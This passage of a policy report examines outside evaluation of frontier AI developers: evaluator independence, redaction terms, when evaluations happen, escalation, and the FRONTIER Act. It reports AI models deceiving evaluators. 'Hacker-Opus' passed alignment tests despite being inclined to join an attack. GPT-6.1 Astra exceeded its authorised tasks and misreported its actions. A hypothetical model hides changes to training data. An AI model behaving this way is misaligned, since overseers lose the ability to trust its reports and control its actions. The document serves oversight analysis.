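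The researchers deny wrongdoing, and say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. Each described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said that a manager told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
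- Balesni said that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. He was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the three researchers' open letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.
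- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to a manager's email. By her account, which Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация* relays, she had received the access for recruitment work and had asked the company to remove it afterwards. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the manager at once.

The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. Using disappearing messages could be an attempt to hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the secrets it wants to protect. But because it has stayed silent, other employees can't tell which conversations with evaluators are safe. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company did not claim to have told the three what the additional breach was.

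The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from outside oversight. OpenAI did not do so in the most obvious way, since within seven weeks of the dismissals it had signed new agreements with METR and three other organisations. The researchers also feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is much harder to check. If few employees approach Apollo during its four months at OpenAI, they may have nothing to report, or they may be afraid to speak after what happened to Korbak. At the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

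Anthropic's rule might not have prevented the dispute. OpenAI suspected a leak about model designs, and Anthropic also forbids its staff to discuss model architecture with METR. The difference is that Anthropic has told its employees this in advance. Employees who know the three forbidden subjects can talk freely about everything else, though they may still hesitate when a safety problem lies in the secret design itself.

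## Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and what they may publish

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some respects and still depend on it heavily in others. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic have access to most of what the company's own risk staff can see. But Anthropic chose them, can remove some kinds of information from their reports, and could end the arrangement, since no law requires it.

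### Six parts of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects her, who pays her, and whether she owns shares in the developer or hopes to work there later. It also depends on whether she needs the developer's goodwill to keep her access, who decides how she investigates, and who controls what she publishes. The table roughly rates METR's embedded work at Anthropic on each of these factors, under the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026.

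| Part | Arrangement | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | Low |
| Money | METR lives on donations and takes no fee, but gets free tokens | High, with a reservation |
| Shares and later jobs | Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no stake in it; the requirement does not cover later jobs | Medium |
| Continued access | Anthropic can end it | Low |
| Method | METR makes its own assessments, using whatever access it has | High |
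| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories | Fairly high |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists four requirements that Anthropic set for its evaluators: the rule on shares, deep expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it. METR meets this condition less clearly, because its team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops. KSL also reports that METR uses the tokens it gets from AI companies for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

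Free tokens can be worth as much as a substantial fee, as the bill for AI analysis in the Hugging Face inquiry showed. METR used its free tokens mostly for data analysis during its 11-week study of acceleration at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. Without them, it would have had to find the money elsewhere or analyze much less data.

The high rating for method also needs some qualification. Brinsa notes that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions in the acceleration study, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Anthropic could therefore limit what METR was able to analyse.

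### How a client gets the findings it wants

A developer that selects its own evaluator can get favourable findings without anyone lying. Suppose ten equally competent evaluators would split evenly on whether a borderline model is safe enough. If the evaluator is chosen at random, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If the developer reads all ten evaluators' earlier reports and picks the most lenient evaluator, the model will almost certainly pass.

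Payment strengthens this effect over time. Evaluators who pass borderline cases get hired again, while stricter ones get less work. An evaluator who knows this may begin to give the client the benefit of the doubt on small matters, such as whether to spend another week investigating a strange transcript.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. Koivula and Tlaie add that, according to empirical work on financial auditing, such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. They count shareholdings and the prospect of a later job among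 these incentives, and think any of them can weaken scrutiny even without outright fraud.

The comparison fits some AI evaluators better than others. Andersen's consulting business gave it a reason to keep Enron happy, but METR has no such business with Anthropic. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. A large consultancy like Accenture would be closer to Andersen's position if it earned money from the developer in other ways. AI evaluators also have far fewer agreed rules than accountants, which leaves more to their judgment, so the bias could be larger.

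METR depends on developers for access in some of the same ways that Andersen depended on clients for fees. In its spring risk report on four developers, METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies and that this affected the assessment. It let companies leave silently, set a relatively high bar for which redactions to fight, and tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons may have kept the companies cooperative, but a developer with unusually poor monitoring has less reason to improve if nobody can see that it is the worst of the four.

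METR also appears able to criticise a developer and keep its access. In May 2026 it said publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both the original review and an updated one, and explained the differences in an appendix. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is encouraging, but Anthropic may be unusually tolerant, and outsiders can't see which criticisms an evaluator decided not to make.

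### Other ways to choose and pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time of their proposal, top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. By Brundage and colleagues' very uncertain estimates, even the smallest of these contributions would pay for several moderate-assurance audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would decide who qualified as an evaluator and which methods were acceptable.

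The fund would stop a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator or cutting off a strict one's pay. But developers would still supply the money together, and all of them might prefer lenient standards. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the first members and provide the first capital, which would give developers influence over the fund from the start. Contributions would be voluntary unless a government required them. The fund could assign an evaluator to a company, but it couldn't force the company to give the evaluator access.

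A government could do that, if it had the legal power. It could send its own staff, as Khan suggests, or choose a private evaluator and have the developer pay a fixed fee. But a government has its own interests. It may want its country's AI companies to stay ahead, or may not want to regulate them. KSL notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Officials also need enough expertise to tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

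Cooling-off periods make evaluators wait before taking a job with a developer whose models they evaluated. Charnock and colleagues suggest them mainly to protect trade secrets, but an evaluator who can't join the developer for a year also has less reason to please it. However, few people can do this work, and some may turn down evaluation jobs that come with a year's ban on better-paid ones.

Evaluators may also have a conflict of interest if they own shares in AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some of the technical talent for assessments may come from these companies, and that former employees usually can't sell their shares until after a certain period. A strict ban on shareholdings would exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates. Assigning them to a different developer wouldn't fully solve the problem, because someone with shares in OpenAI might profit if Anthropic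 did badly.

METR's own remedy is to refuse payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves the evaluator dependent on donors. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic funding as unpredictable and insufficient to support the field on a large scale. Refusing payment also doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators who work with a single developer, as the United Kingdom requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation keeps evaluators from getting too comfortable with the developer, but knowledge that takes months to build is lost when they leave. METR changed its mind several times about the obstacles to faster progress at Anthropic as it received more detailed data. A new team's term might end before it had revised its first view.

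In the longer run, insurers might become the evaluators' clients. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge much lower premiums to developers that pass a credible assessment. Because insurers have to pay for accidents, they have more reason to want an accurate assessment than a flattering one. But harm from AI is hard to insure because it could be global and affect many policyholders at once. Koivula and Tlaie also think the idea needs strong liability laws to work.

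The pooled fund seems the best of these options for choosing and paying evaluators, provided that developers don't control it. None of the private remedies does much to secure evaluators' continued access. That would require a duty on developers to admit evaluators they hadn't chosen and might not like.

### Six people at each company

These remedies depend on having enough evaluators to choose from. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is to have six at OpenAI. METR's acceleration study took roughly 28 person-weeks to address a few related questions at one company, with substantial help from the company's researchers.

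Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of procedure. He expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal risk reviews, incident reports and test results while trying to design their own evaluations. In his experience of security audits, two people in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and can only sample the rest.

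John Strand, who owns another security firm, was much more positive, calling the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoping it would become standard. He and Krell agree that the access is worth having, though both work for companies that sell security services and are not entirely disinterested. Krell's point about sampling does fit what METR has done so far. A single METR researcher found several holes in Anthropic's monitoring in March, and a team of six could probably find many more. But if their report doesn't mention some part of the company, the most likely reason is that nobody had time to look at it.

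Clubic reports that the six team members work behind an internal information barrier, and that even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means the team can't freely consult the METR researcher who knows most about a problem.

### Publication terms, from weakest to strongest

By the autumn of 2026, METR had worked under several kinds of publication terms. The table orders the main ones by how much discretion they gave the evaluator.

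| Work | What the developer could do | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | Review the post, and block conclusions that relied on non-public information | Publish whatever relied only on public information |
| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Refuse permission to publish | Publish with permission |
| Frontier Risk Report, four developers | Withdraw silently, and redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Publish the report without approval |
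| METR's acceleration study, Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Publish its main conclusions, and disclose whether findings depended on redactions |
| Anthropic's upper two tiers | Require redactions in narrow categories | Publish without approval, and dispute redactions in public |

The OpenAI terms were the weakest. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR said they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR had made no changes it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

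An understanding like this may work well as long as the findings are harmless. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's most serious threshold, so OpenAI had little reason to use its legal rights. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if METR had concluded that the model met the threshold.

The spring risk report was an improvement because the four companies could not veto it. METR showed them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only minor changes in response. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without the public finding out. If a fifth developer had joined and then left because it disliked its private report, readers would have seen the same four names, so they can't tell whether the report describes typical developers or only those willing to stay.

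METR also mentioned redactions in that report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so it did not flag every case where the companies removed interesting details that supported its main claims. It stated at the top of the report that, except where the text noted otherwise, nothing important to the conclusions was missing. This is a little like an auditor's clean opinion, and readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment of what is important.

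Anthropic's October terms go further. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says the categories that can be redacted include customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR mostly can't see this information, so redacting it would remove little from a report. But Clubic reports that Anthropic also treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets. If the categories include those details, Anthropic could redact a large part of any report on how models help to build their successors.

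Apollo's terms at OpenAI are harder to rank because of their most unusual rule. Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that nobody read a monitor's alerts over a long weekend. If Apollo has the alert records, it can check the claim and publish the result. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo could report only that it was unable to assess how quickly staff responded, which might make a careful reader suspect a problem but wouldn't reveal what it was.

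### What remains of a redacted report

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on its acceleration study, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included the detailed description of the data METR had seen, which METR replaced with a summary.

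METR put a redaction summary at the top of the public version and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

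METR conceded that the report was not transparent about its evidence, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal. The full passage appears in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's reprint of the report's opening.

Taken together, the evidence that METR could not publish does not seem to have changed its estimate much. After seeing all the evidence, most of the team settled on a figure of around 2, close to the 1.9 from the published benchmark analysis, with a somewhat wider range of uncertainty.

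The evidence METR was not allowed to publish may have made it more confident that the acceleration was real. But that evidence has several plausible interpretations, so it does not obviously strengthen METR's case, and METR's published uncertainty remained wide. This makes it hard to agree with Mowshowitz, who thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than the one it published.

The other conclusions are harder to check. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but readers can't see all the evidence it used to weigh this explanation against others. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that the company's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. The published report therefore contains some reason to doubt the 80% figure, but not enough evidence to calculate a better one.

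METR's view that no significant bottleneck was likely to stop progress in the next 12 months requires even more trust from outsiders because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redaction matters a lot because whether something will slow the feedback loop is central to the disagreement over an intelligence explosion. METR was also not confident in this finding, so outsiders should probably give it less weight than the estimate of current speed.

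One reason to believe the report is that some of it was awkward for Anthropic. On the same day, METR published its judgment that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and Anthropic did not prevent it from doing so. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who could see the data, also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. However, the main finding could also help Anthropic. Rapid progress may alarm regulators, but it can also attract investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

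### Why developers want control

McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

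The safety argument for redaction is serious. If a new training method accounts for much of a company's acceleration, a report describing it might help a dozen other companies accelerate too. But the company has a commercial reason to hide the same facts, so an outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. The safety argument also becomes stronger as the findings become more alarming, so it could justify the most secrecy when the public most needs to check the evidence.

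Developers also want control because some information would help malicious users and because METR's staff may work with competing companies. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in the story NDTV carried, that disputes and redactions arise because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Another said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

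METR itself thinks it is very reasonable for a company to check a report for accidental leaks, and valuable for companies to be able to share technical details in confidence. Developers would probably show evaluators much less if everything they showed were likely to be published. That is a good reason to let a developer remove technical details, but a poor reason to let it block a conclusion about risk, because the public can usually learn that a model is dangerous without learning how to build it.

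Letting more people check the work privately could address the worry about a roadmap, because the details wouldn't reach every competitor. A second evaluator could read METR's full report under the same confidentiality rules and tell the public whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz prefers to involve Congress. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants it to see the full report and whatever else the company knows. Anthropic would find it harder to refuse Congress, but a second evaluator might be better at keeping secrets and understanding the data.

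### Minimum conditions

Evaluators have begun to set their own terms. AEF-1, the voluntary standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, is meant to guarantee minimum levels of independence, access and transparency in external evaluations. It calls for "sufficient" technical access, but what counts as sufficient depends on the question. Access through an interface may be enough to find out whether a model can explain how to grow a virus, but not whether anyone at the company reads its monitors' alerts. An evaluator who applies the standard therefore has to state the question first and then say whether the access was sufficient to answer it.

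In its more specific proposal of 14 October, METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Its arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to this. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR, and METR published its acceleration study a week after the work ended. OpenAI's arrangement lets Apollo be open about the limits of its assessment, but falls short on private interviews with employees not on the approved list.

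None of METR's three conditions concerns who selects the evaluator, so a developer could meet all three and still invite only the organisations it expected to be lenient.

Minimum conditions also have little force unless evaluators turn down work that doesn't meet them. SecureBio, for example, went ahead with its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra despite having far less time than AEF-1 suggests. Refusing would have meant less outside testing of a powerful model shortly before its release, and OpenAI might have found another evaluator. If the few organisations that can do this work refused together, a developer that wanted an outside evaluation would have to offer better terms.

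## When evaluation happens and what follows from a bad result

A test shortly before release leaves a developer little time to act on a bad result, and it may come too late if the model has already helped build its successor. Evaluators could test earlier or more often, but any schedule will miss something.

### Six moments for an evaluation

| Moment | What an evaluator can catch | What she is likely to miss |
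|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Dangerous abilities and habits, before staff rely on the model | Faults that appear only with real permissions or after later changes |
| During training | Rewards for bad behaviour, and habits that later become hard to see | How staff will use the finished model |
| At fixed intervals | Gradual changes, and whether earlier repairs have lasted | Anything that comes and goes between visits |
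| After an incident | What went wrong and which safeguard failed | Problems that nobody has noticed yet |
| Continuously | Changes as they happen | Whatever the team has no time for or has grown used to |
| Before release | What the public product can do | What the model did inside the company, and models the company never releases |

A check before internal use is hard to require because internal use often has no clear beginning. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model can move gradually from experiments to work the company relies on. An engineer might ask a checkpoint to explain a bug on Monday and let it repair the training code by Friday. Kwon and Casper suggest that a rule could instead use a measurable trigger, such as the total compute spent running the model. This would be harder to game but might not track risk well, because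 a million routine summaries would count for far more than one change to the next model's grader.

A misaligned model can also pass the check if the tests don't detect the misalignment. Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking model at Anthropic, known as "Hacker-Opus". The company's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in it, but the same checkpoint was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

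Evaluation during training can show when a behavior appeared. For example, while OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the rate at which the model wrote that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator who tested only the final checkpoint would see the higher figure but not what caused the rise. Tests on checkpoints can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

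When evaluators visit at fixed intervals, problems can go unnoticed between visits. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January and then changes daily throughout February through further training, new tools and new workflows. By March its abilities may be substantially different, though no single change seemed important enough to report. If evaluators visit every three months, an average of about six weeks will pass between a fault arising at a random time and the next visit. If they visit every six months, the average is about three months. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so evaluators visiting every six months could have had three models to assess at once.

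A developer that knows the date of a visit can also prepare by tidying its documents or telling staff what to say. Inspectors of nuclear materials, food and medicines therefore sometimes arrive unannounced. Charnock and colleagues think unannounced visits would be harder at an AI company, which has to vet visitors and set up their devices, and might have to pause or modify a large training run to accommodate them.

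Another option is to evaluate a model when something important changes, such as its tools, permissions or monitoring. This uses scarce evaluators where they are most needed, but it relies on the developer to tell them about the change. A developer that splits a large change into twenty small ones might judge in good faith that none of them needs a review. Waiting for an incident avoids that problem, but the evaluation then comes too late to prevent the harm from that incident.

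Continuous evaluation leaves the fewest gaps, and other industries already use it. American regulators station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and keep staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The main drawbacks are that it takes many people and that evaluators risk becoming too friendly with their hosts. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators based outside the developer could periodically review their embedded team's findings. At Anthropic, this might require an exception to the barrier that prevents other METR staff from seeing METR's embedded work.

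### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking for further instructions, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that also attributes the decision to safety standards.

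This worked as a check on what reaches the public. OpenAI found a problem in testing and gave up a major product shortly before its developer conference. But no outside body made the decision, and a developer that had less money or faced a stronger rival might have decided that the same results were good enough.

The decision did much less to limit internal use. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the bar is particularly high for models released to users. This suggests that a model can fail the test for release and still be good enough for OpenAI's own staff. A lower bar for staff is sensible in some ways, because employees are fewer and easier to supervise than the public. But the faults OpenAI found could be more dangerous inside the company. An agent that misreports its work to a customer may waste a day, but if it misreports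 a change to the training pipeline, an engineer may build the mistake into the next model.

Shelving a release also leaves a developer free to reuse the base model, which is the network after pretraining and before the later training that shapes much of its behaviour. Rai does not report what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra's base model. If the deception came from badly designed reinforcement learning tasks, the best repair might be to return to the base model and repeat that stage with better tasks. But if the tendency was already present after pretraining, the next product could inherit it. A test of the finished model can't distinguish these cases, but an evaluator with access to checkpoints saved during training might be able to.

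A rule based on release would therefore have kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers and then had no further effect until OpenAI wanted to launch something else. A better rule would also have made internal use depend on the results. For example, it might have required OpenAI to withdraw the model's permission to change training code until someone had shown that the model reported its actions accurately.

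### Who can stop the work?

Charnock and colleagues propose escalating a bad result first to a senior employee, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government. Under this plan, the evaluator has no power to stop anything.

A senior employee responsible for safety could be the quickest to act, because she is on site and already knows the systems. She can halt internal use only if the company has given her that authority, and she would probably need the chief executive's agreement to halt the training of a successor. She may also have reasons to play down a finding that would cost her employer a lot of money. Charnock and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as an example of this role. A co-founder of the company holds that post, so he probably has more influence than most safety officers, and more to lose from a long halt.

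A board can normally order management to stop a project, including a training run. Charnock and colleagues give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples of bodies that could receive serious or unresolved concerns. Such a body is useful only if it is independent of management and has the authority to require action. Their paper doesn't specify which findings should go to such a body. Without an agreed threshold, an evaluator and a safety officer could disagree for weeks about whether a concern was serious enough to report to it. An evaluator who visits only occasionally might not learn until her next visit that nobody had dealt with the concern.

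As the last step, the evaluator would send a government body a largely unredacted report on her concerns. Charnock and colleagues would limit this to particularly serious cases, such as an imminent threat to safety or a possible breach of the law. They accept that this reporting will be hard to arrange while developers can decline to host evaluators. They also want individual evaluators to be free to report serious wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation, in case the agreed route fails.

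METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 seems to have had no formal steps for escalating a bad result. METR found that Anthropic wasn't monitoring subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts to do part of its task, and Anthropic fixed this within 24 hours. Informal reporting can work when a fix is easy and both sides want it, but it has not been tested on a finding that would require a developer to stop using its best model.

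### Findings that inform and findings that bind

An evaluator's finding is advisory if the developer may read it, disagree and carry on, and binding if it obliges somebody to act. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model sometimes hides changes it has made to its successor's training data. If the finding is advisory, the safety officer can order more tests while the model keeps working. If it is binding, the agreement might require suspending the model's access to that data until the evaluator has tested a fix.

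Under one intermediate arrangement, developers would have to respond to recommendations but could decline to follow them. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, with a timetable, and their reasons for declining the rest. Public embarrassment may be enough to make a developer repair a monitor, but it would be a weak defence against a dangerous training run if the developer had attractive commercial reasons to continue.

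Critics of voluntary review have focused on this distinction. In May 2026, the White House was considering a plan to examine new models before release, possibly without the power to block them. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argued that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also objected that companies would help design their own review.

Binding rules also have drawbacks. Evaluators make mistakes, and a false alarm could halt months of work. If any bad result automatically stopped a training run, a developer would also have more reason to argue about what evaluators could see. It seems sensible to make small, reversible consequences automatic, such as removing one permission, and to let a person or body that can weigh the evidence decide on a full halt.

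### What existing law covers

Kwon and Casper examined how American and European rules treated internal use as of January 2026, and found three gaps. It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use. Many checks happen at fixed points, while companies change their internal systems continuously. And regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist, because a model without customers generates no reviews, complaints or news coverage.

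The third gap creates a circular problem, because a regulator usually has to show that a company falls under a law before it can demand documents, and those documents may be the only evidence that the company does. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal law proposed in 2025, would let the government request a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The Act's ban on deploying noncompliant models would also have no effect on a model that never left the company.

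Europe's rules probably cover some models that developers use only internally. The EU AI Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use. It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think the exemption should not cover a model that speeds up commercial development. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, a general-purpose model that the developer builds into such a system counts as having been placed on the market. The accompanying Code of Practice generally requires companies that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models.

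But Kwon and Casper also report that, for models used only internally, European regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The detailed report on a particular model is due when the developer places it on the market. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, though, one might expect the detailed report to be due for internal models too. In Kwon and Casper's account, no regulator appears to have settled the question. Developers also have considerable discretion to decide when a change is big enough to require a new assessment.

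California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly address internal use, in almost identical language. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk from it, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively". The state receives no underlying test data, and neither law provides for an independent check of the summary. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows why independent access to the data matters, since METR had to see the evidence to tell that it did not support the conclusion.

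The two laws also differ in ways that affect what outsiders learn. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. New York also makes large developers register, which helps officials know whom to watch. California protects certain employees who report dangers, but New York's law had no equivalent as of January 2026.

Early drafts of both laws required audits, according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. This is different from evaluating a model, because an auditor might correctly report that a developer had complied even if its models were dangerous. That difference may explain why NPR reported that no law yet requires a developer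 to submit to third-party evaluation.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company faces no legal penalty under it for ignoring an evaluator's findings.

| Rule | Outside examination | Does it cover a model used only internally? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Independent evaluation of models, for companies that sign the Code | Probably, once the model is in operational use, but regulators may see little detail |
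| California SB 53 | None required | Yes, for large developers, though "extensive" use is undefined |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Yes, on the same terms, with a link to New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance | Probably; the audit duty applies to the developer and does not wait for a release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly compliance audit, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers | Yes, explicitly |
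| White House accord | Voluntary pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator | Only if the company and its evaluator include internal use |

### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with several colleagues on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

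The bill divides developers by size. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its safety practices were good enough. Policy Gradients notes that this is a more demanding question than whether the company had followed its own rules.

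The verifier's work would cover risks from internal use. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill, would require the developer to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request. The verifier would report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not remove unfavorable passages before officials saw them. This would be a significant improvement on the voluntary arrangements of 2026.

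A finding could also lead to a halt. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
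4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. The verifier must report the danger, but the Secretary only has to consider that finding, and only the Secretary's order is binding.

The bill sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must be present or impending and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but nothing reported about it suggests damage on that scale. Very fast progress in AI research would not qualify by itself. Neither would a subtle fault that a model was passing to its successor, unless officials could connect the fault to an impending disaster, and by then the successor might already be finished.

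Even a valid order might not stop the successor's training. If the Secretary suspended internal use of the older model, its developer could continue developing the successor with other models and human engineers. To halt the training itself, the Secretary would probably have to find that the successor posed an imminent risk, which is difficult to show before training is finished.

The size limits also leave a gap, because a company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests. A developer that spent billions on models, used them only to build better ones and sold almost nothing could avoid the framework, the audits and the verifier. The emergency orders could still apply to it, but there would be no verifier to warn the government of the danger.

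Outside assessment could easily begin more than 18 months after the bill became law. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier received its licence. Another analysis, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would implement it.

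The bill would prevent states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. Unless the timing changes, the limits on states could take effect well before the verifiers are in place.

### Should a government be able to block a model?

The US government has already used other powers to block a model. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but was treated very differently. The government later lifted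 the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

Sexton takes this as an argument for a formal power to block releases, with mandatory review and published reasons. He argues that an informal power leaves developers unsure what to expect and makes a decision look political even when it isn't. He criticises the FRONTIER Act for never requiring anyone to decide, before a launch, whether the public should have the model at all. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, and to reverse them.

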